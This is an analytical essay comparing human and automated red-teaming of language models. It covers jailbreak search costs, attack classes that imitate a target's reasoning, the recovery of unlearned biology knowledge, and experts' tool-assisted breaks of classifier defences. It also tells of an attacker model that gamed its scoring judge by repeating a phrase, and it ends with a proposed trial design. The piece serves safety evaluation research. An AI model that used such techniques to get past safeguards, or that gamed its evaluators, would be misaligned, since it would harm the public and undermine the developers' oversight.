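The cost of automated search varies far more. FAR.AI's random search cost $58 per universal jailbreak on one model and over $14,200 on another without finding any. OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip. If an hour on that chip costs $1 and an hour of an expert's time costs $100, the same money would buy 7,000 expert hours, or about three and a half years of full-time work.

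Automation can also save time preparing tests. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an agent that chooses and combines more than 45 known attacks after a person states the goal in plain language. They claim it reduces weeks of work to hours, and report about 85% success against Meta's Llama Scout. Their evidence is a case study of one model by the company that built the agent, and it doesn't show how long a skilled team would have taken without the agent. Even if the claim is right, most of the time saved is in assembling the test, and a person still has to decide what is worth testing.

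### New kinds of attack

Human testers can notice problems that nobody asked them to look for, whereas a search program needs a goal and a score. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives an example from GPT-4o's speech feature. Testers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice, which was unintended. A program built to elicit help with weapons would not have recorded this as a success. Human testers also identified a category of "visual synonyms" that could get around safeguards.

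Programs are more competitive at finding new ways to reach a goal that someone has already set. Wallace and colleagues credit an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of attack, text that imitates the target's own reasoning. But people used the same idea in nearly 13,900 submissions to the competition in late 2025, where it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. OpenAI doesn't say exactly when its attacker found the technique, so it isn't clear who was first. If people and the program found it independently, human and automated searches overlap more than talk of human creativity suggests.

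Most people in a crowd may not add much variety either. Dziemian and colleagues looked for successful attacks that worked in at least three scenarios with only small changes, and found five groups. Attacks in the largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In four of the five groups, all the attacks came from one person, a different person for each group. A developer who hires ten testers at random could easily miss people like these, so the variety of attacks in a large competition is a poor guide to what a small team will find.

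### The harm in what attackers obtain

Counting successes gives a vague answer the same weight as a dangerous one. On Crucible, attackers usually try to extract a secret string, which is harmless. In the prompt-injection competitions, the organisers chose the harmful action in advance, so attackers couldn't do better by causing more damage. These results therefore barely help to show whether people or programs get the more dangerous material out of a model.

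In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested a model that had been trained to lose its knowledge of dangerous biology. On 43 questions, people recovered correct answers 25.6 percentage points more often than the six automated attacks combined. The human testers had 240 hours between them and no time limit on any one question. Li and colleagues graded the answers by hand because their automatic judge wasn't suited to technical biology.

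The testers had no technical experience in biosecurity and succeeded less often than they had on the ordinary harmful requests. Li and colleagues suspect that attackers need training in a subject to extract highly technical knowledge. An expert can ask better follow-up questions and is more likely to notice a wrong answer. A modern attacker model may contain more knowledge of biology than most red-teamers have, so automated attacks could outperform human ones here. However, Souly and colleagues found that some automated attacks lower the quality of the target's answers, though PAIR did not.

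### Experts who use automated tools

People using automated tools have broken some of the best-defended targets. Outside experts used such tools to find universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's two-stage cascade after the company's bounty hunters had failed to. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and the experts may have had more skill, time or access than the bounty hunters, so the difference can't be attributed to the tools alone.

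The UK AI Security Institute's successful attack on Constitutional Classifiers was automated too. Once researchers have designed such an attack, a program can carry out a search that would exhaust a person. The bounty results are therefore weak evidence that a system can resist someone with both expertise and good software.

FAR.AI's tests isolate the effect of expert judgement more clearly, because the same software ran the random and expert-guided searches. The guided search was much more successful on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is strong evidence that expert judgement improves a crude search. An attacker model that learns from the target's replies might make many of the same choices without an expert, but FAR.AI did not test one.

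Penligent says the institute found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 despite OpenAI's enormous automated search. This shows the value of a second team with different methods. It doesn't show that manual red-teaming works better than automated red-teaming, because the institute's testers may have used automation themselves.

### Can automation replace people?

Someone who wants to stop paying human red-teamers could argue as follows:

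1. An automated search breaks as many goals as people do.
2. It finds as many kinds of attack.
3. An automatic judge can reliably tell which attacks worked.
4. All of this is true when both sides have the same budget.

If all four claims held, a developer would gain little from keeping human red-teamers. GPT-Red supports the claim about equal success, at least for prompt injection. Supporters of automation can also reasonably dismiss the human lead in 2024 because those tests used old programs and a single turn. But many people attack a public chatbot, so matching a typical attacker isn't enough. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, the search beat two of the three people who tried every scenario, yet failed in about nine scenarios that someone else broke. More runs may close that gap, but this needs testing, especially on jailbreaks.

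The claim about variety is weaker. Automated attackers can earn rewards for novelty, and Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red finds different attacks even within one environment, while human participants often reuse what already works. This suggests that people aren't alone in being able to invent techniques, but it doesn't address harms that nobody has thought to specify, like the imitated voice. A developer could also ask a language model to propose new harms, but someone would still have to decide which proposals matter.

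The judge, which scores the attacks, is the hardest part of red-teaming to automate, because an attacker trained against a score tends to find the score's flaws. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, one attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence.

Human competitions have judging errors too. In the same study, the automatic scoring sometimes failed, and human judges settled the appeals. Appeals don't correct false successes, because participants have no reason to contest a score in their favor. Bad judging can therefore inflate the results of both human and automated red-teaming, but a program can exploit a scoring flaw thousands of times before anyone checks. A developer can manage this by having people read a sample of the successful attacks, which takes much less time than writing them.

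Unequal budgets have distorted the comparisons in both directions. Li and colleagues allowed up to an hour and a half of human time for each request. If an expert costs $100 an hour and an automated attempt costs $0.10, the same money would buy 1,500 attempts. The original version of PAIR makes at most 90. In Nasr and colleagues' test, the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so extra queries would have helped more in fresh runs than in longer ones.

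OpenAI's test probably favoured GPT-Red because it counted queries per scenario and left out the enormous cost of training the program. OpenAI can spread that cost over many tests, so it is more reasonable for a large developer than for an outsider with one model to check.

The argument therefore supports moving people away from repetitive work, such as trying thousands of variations or retesting old attacks after every update. It doesn't justify removing people altogether, and OpenAI hasn't drawn that conclusion either. Its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* says that the company uses manual, automated and mixed methods, and Wallace and colleagues plan to use GPT-Red alongside human and third-party testing.

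### Designing a fair trial

A fair trial would hold the target, goals and budget constant and change only the attacker. It could work like this:

1. The organisers choose a set of harmful requests and keep one version of a guarded model unchanged throughout.
2. They recruit experienced red-teamers and assign them at random to work by hand or with an attacker model. A third group consists of attacker models working alone.
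3. Every person and every automated run gets the same access to the target, the same feedback, the same description of its defences and the same limit on conversation turns.
4. Each gets the same amount of money per request to cover wages, computing and fees. The organisers also record queries and hours, and report any training costs separately.
5. Subject experts grade each successful reply against an unguarded model's answer, without knowing which group obtained it.
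6. Other reviewers sort the successful attacks into kinds, again without knowing their origin.

The organisers should compare equal numbers of people and program runs, such as one with one and 20 with 20. They should also report results at several budgets, because a program might be behind after $10 of work and ahead after $1,000. A separate session with no fixed goals would test whether people or programs are better at finding harms the organisers had not listed. Programs could take part as long as the same reviewers judged all the findings.

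The trial would have to be much larger than 29 scenarios. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 69% and 75%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about 870 separate requests. For a difference between 65% and 75%, each group would need about 325. Giving every group the same requests would probably reduce these numbers, because differences in difficulty would affect all the groups equally.
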